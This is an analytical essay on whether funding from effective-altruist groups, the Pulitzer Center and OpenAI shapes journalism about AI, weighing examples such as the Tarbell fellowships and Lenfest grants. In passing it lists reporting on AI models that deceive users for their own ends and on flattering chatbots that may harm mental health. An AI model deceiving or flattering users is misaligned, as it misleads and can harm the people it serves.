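The story topics are also weak evidence of effective altruist influence. Of those on the Examiner's list, models that deceive users in pursuit of their own ends are closest to the movement's central worry. Concern about bias and energy use is at least as common among critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces nine journalists who will each receive up to $25,000 to investigate the effects of AI, including its physical infrastructure and surveillance, and criticises technology companies for pushing "extinction narratives".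 Funders who disagree about extinction can evidently want some of the same stories. But the Pulitzer Center also has a point of view, so its fellows' work does not show what reporters without such a sponsor would cover.

The Examiner itself cites studies showing that negative headlines attract far more attention, which gives every newsroom a reason to run critical stories about AI, whoever pays the reporter. It also acknowledges that some fellows cover AI's benefits. The fellow at the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese company whose research became more efficient with AI, and a few days later on a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm mental health. Like the mixed scoops that Tani credits to fellows, these stories suggest that fellows don't follow a rigid party line, but without totals they cannot rule out a milder slant.

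The Examiner also notes that The Argument, a centre-left publication, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and then published several pieces critical of AI. This example has the same weakness, since the grant was for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, and the Examiner does not say what The Argument would have published without it.

For the subpoena story, it is easier to guess what would have happened without Tarbell. The news would clearly have come out anyway, since the San Francisco Standard, Fortune and Puck had all covered the subpoenas before NBC did, and Calvin's account had already gone viral. The Standard and Fortune are not ideal comparisons, because they now appear among the Tarbell Center's partner newsrooms. Without the fellow's salary, NBC might not have had anyone free to pursue the story and find more recipients.

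OpenAI also pays for newsroom fellowships. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company committed another $10 million to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI products. ProPublica describes its two Lenfest fellows as AI engineers, and they explore how newsrooms can use the technology. The conflict is less direct than in Tarbell's programme because these fellows do not report on OpenAI. But a newsroom that builds its tools with free credits from OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and its readers should know that too.
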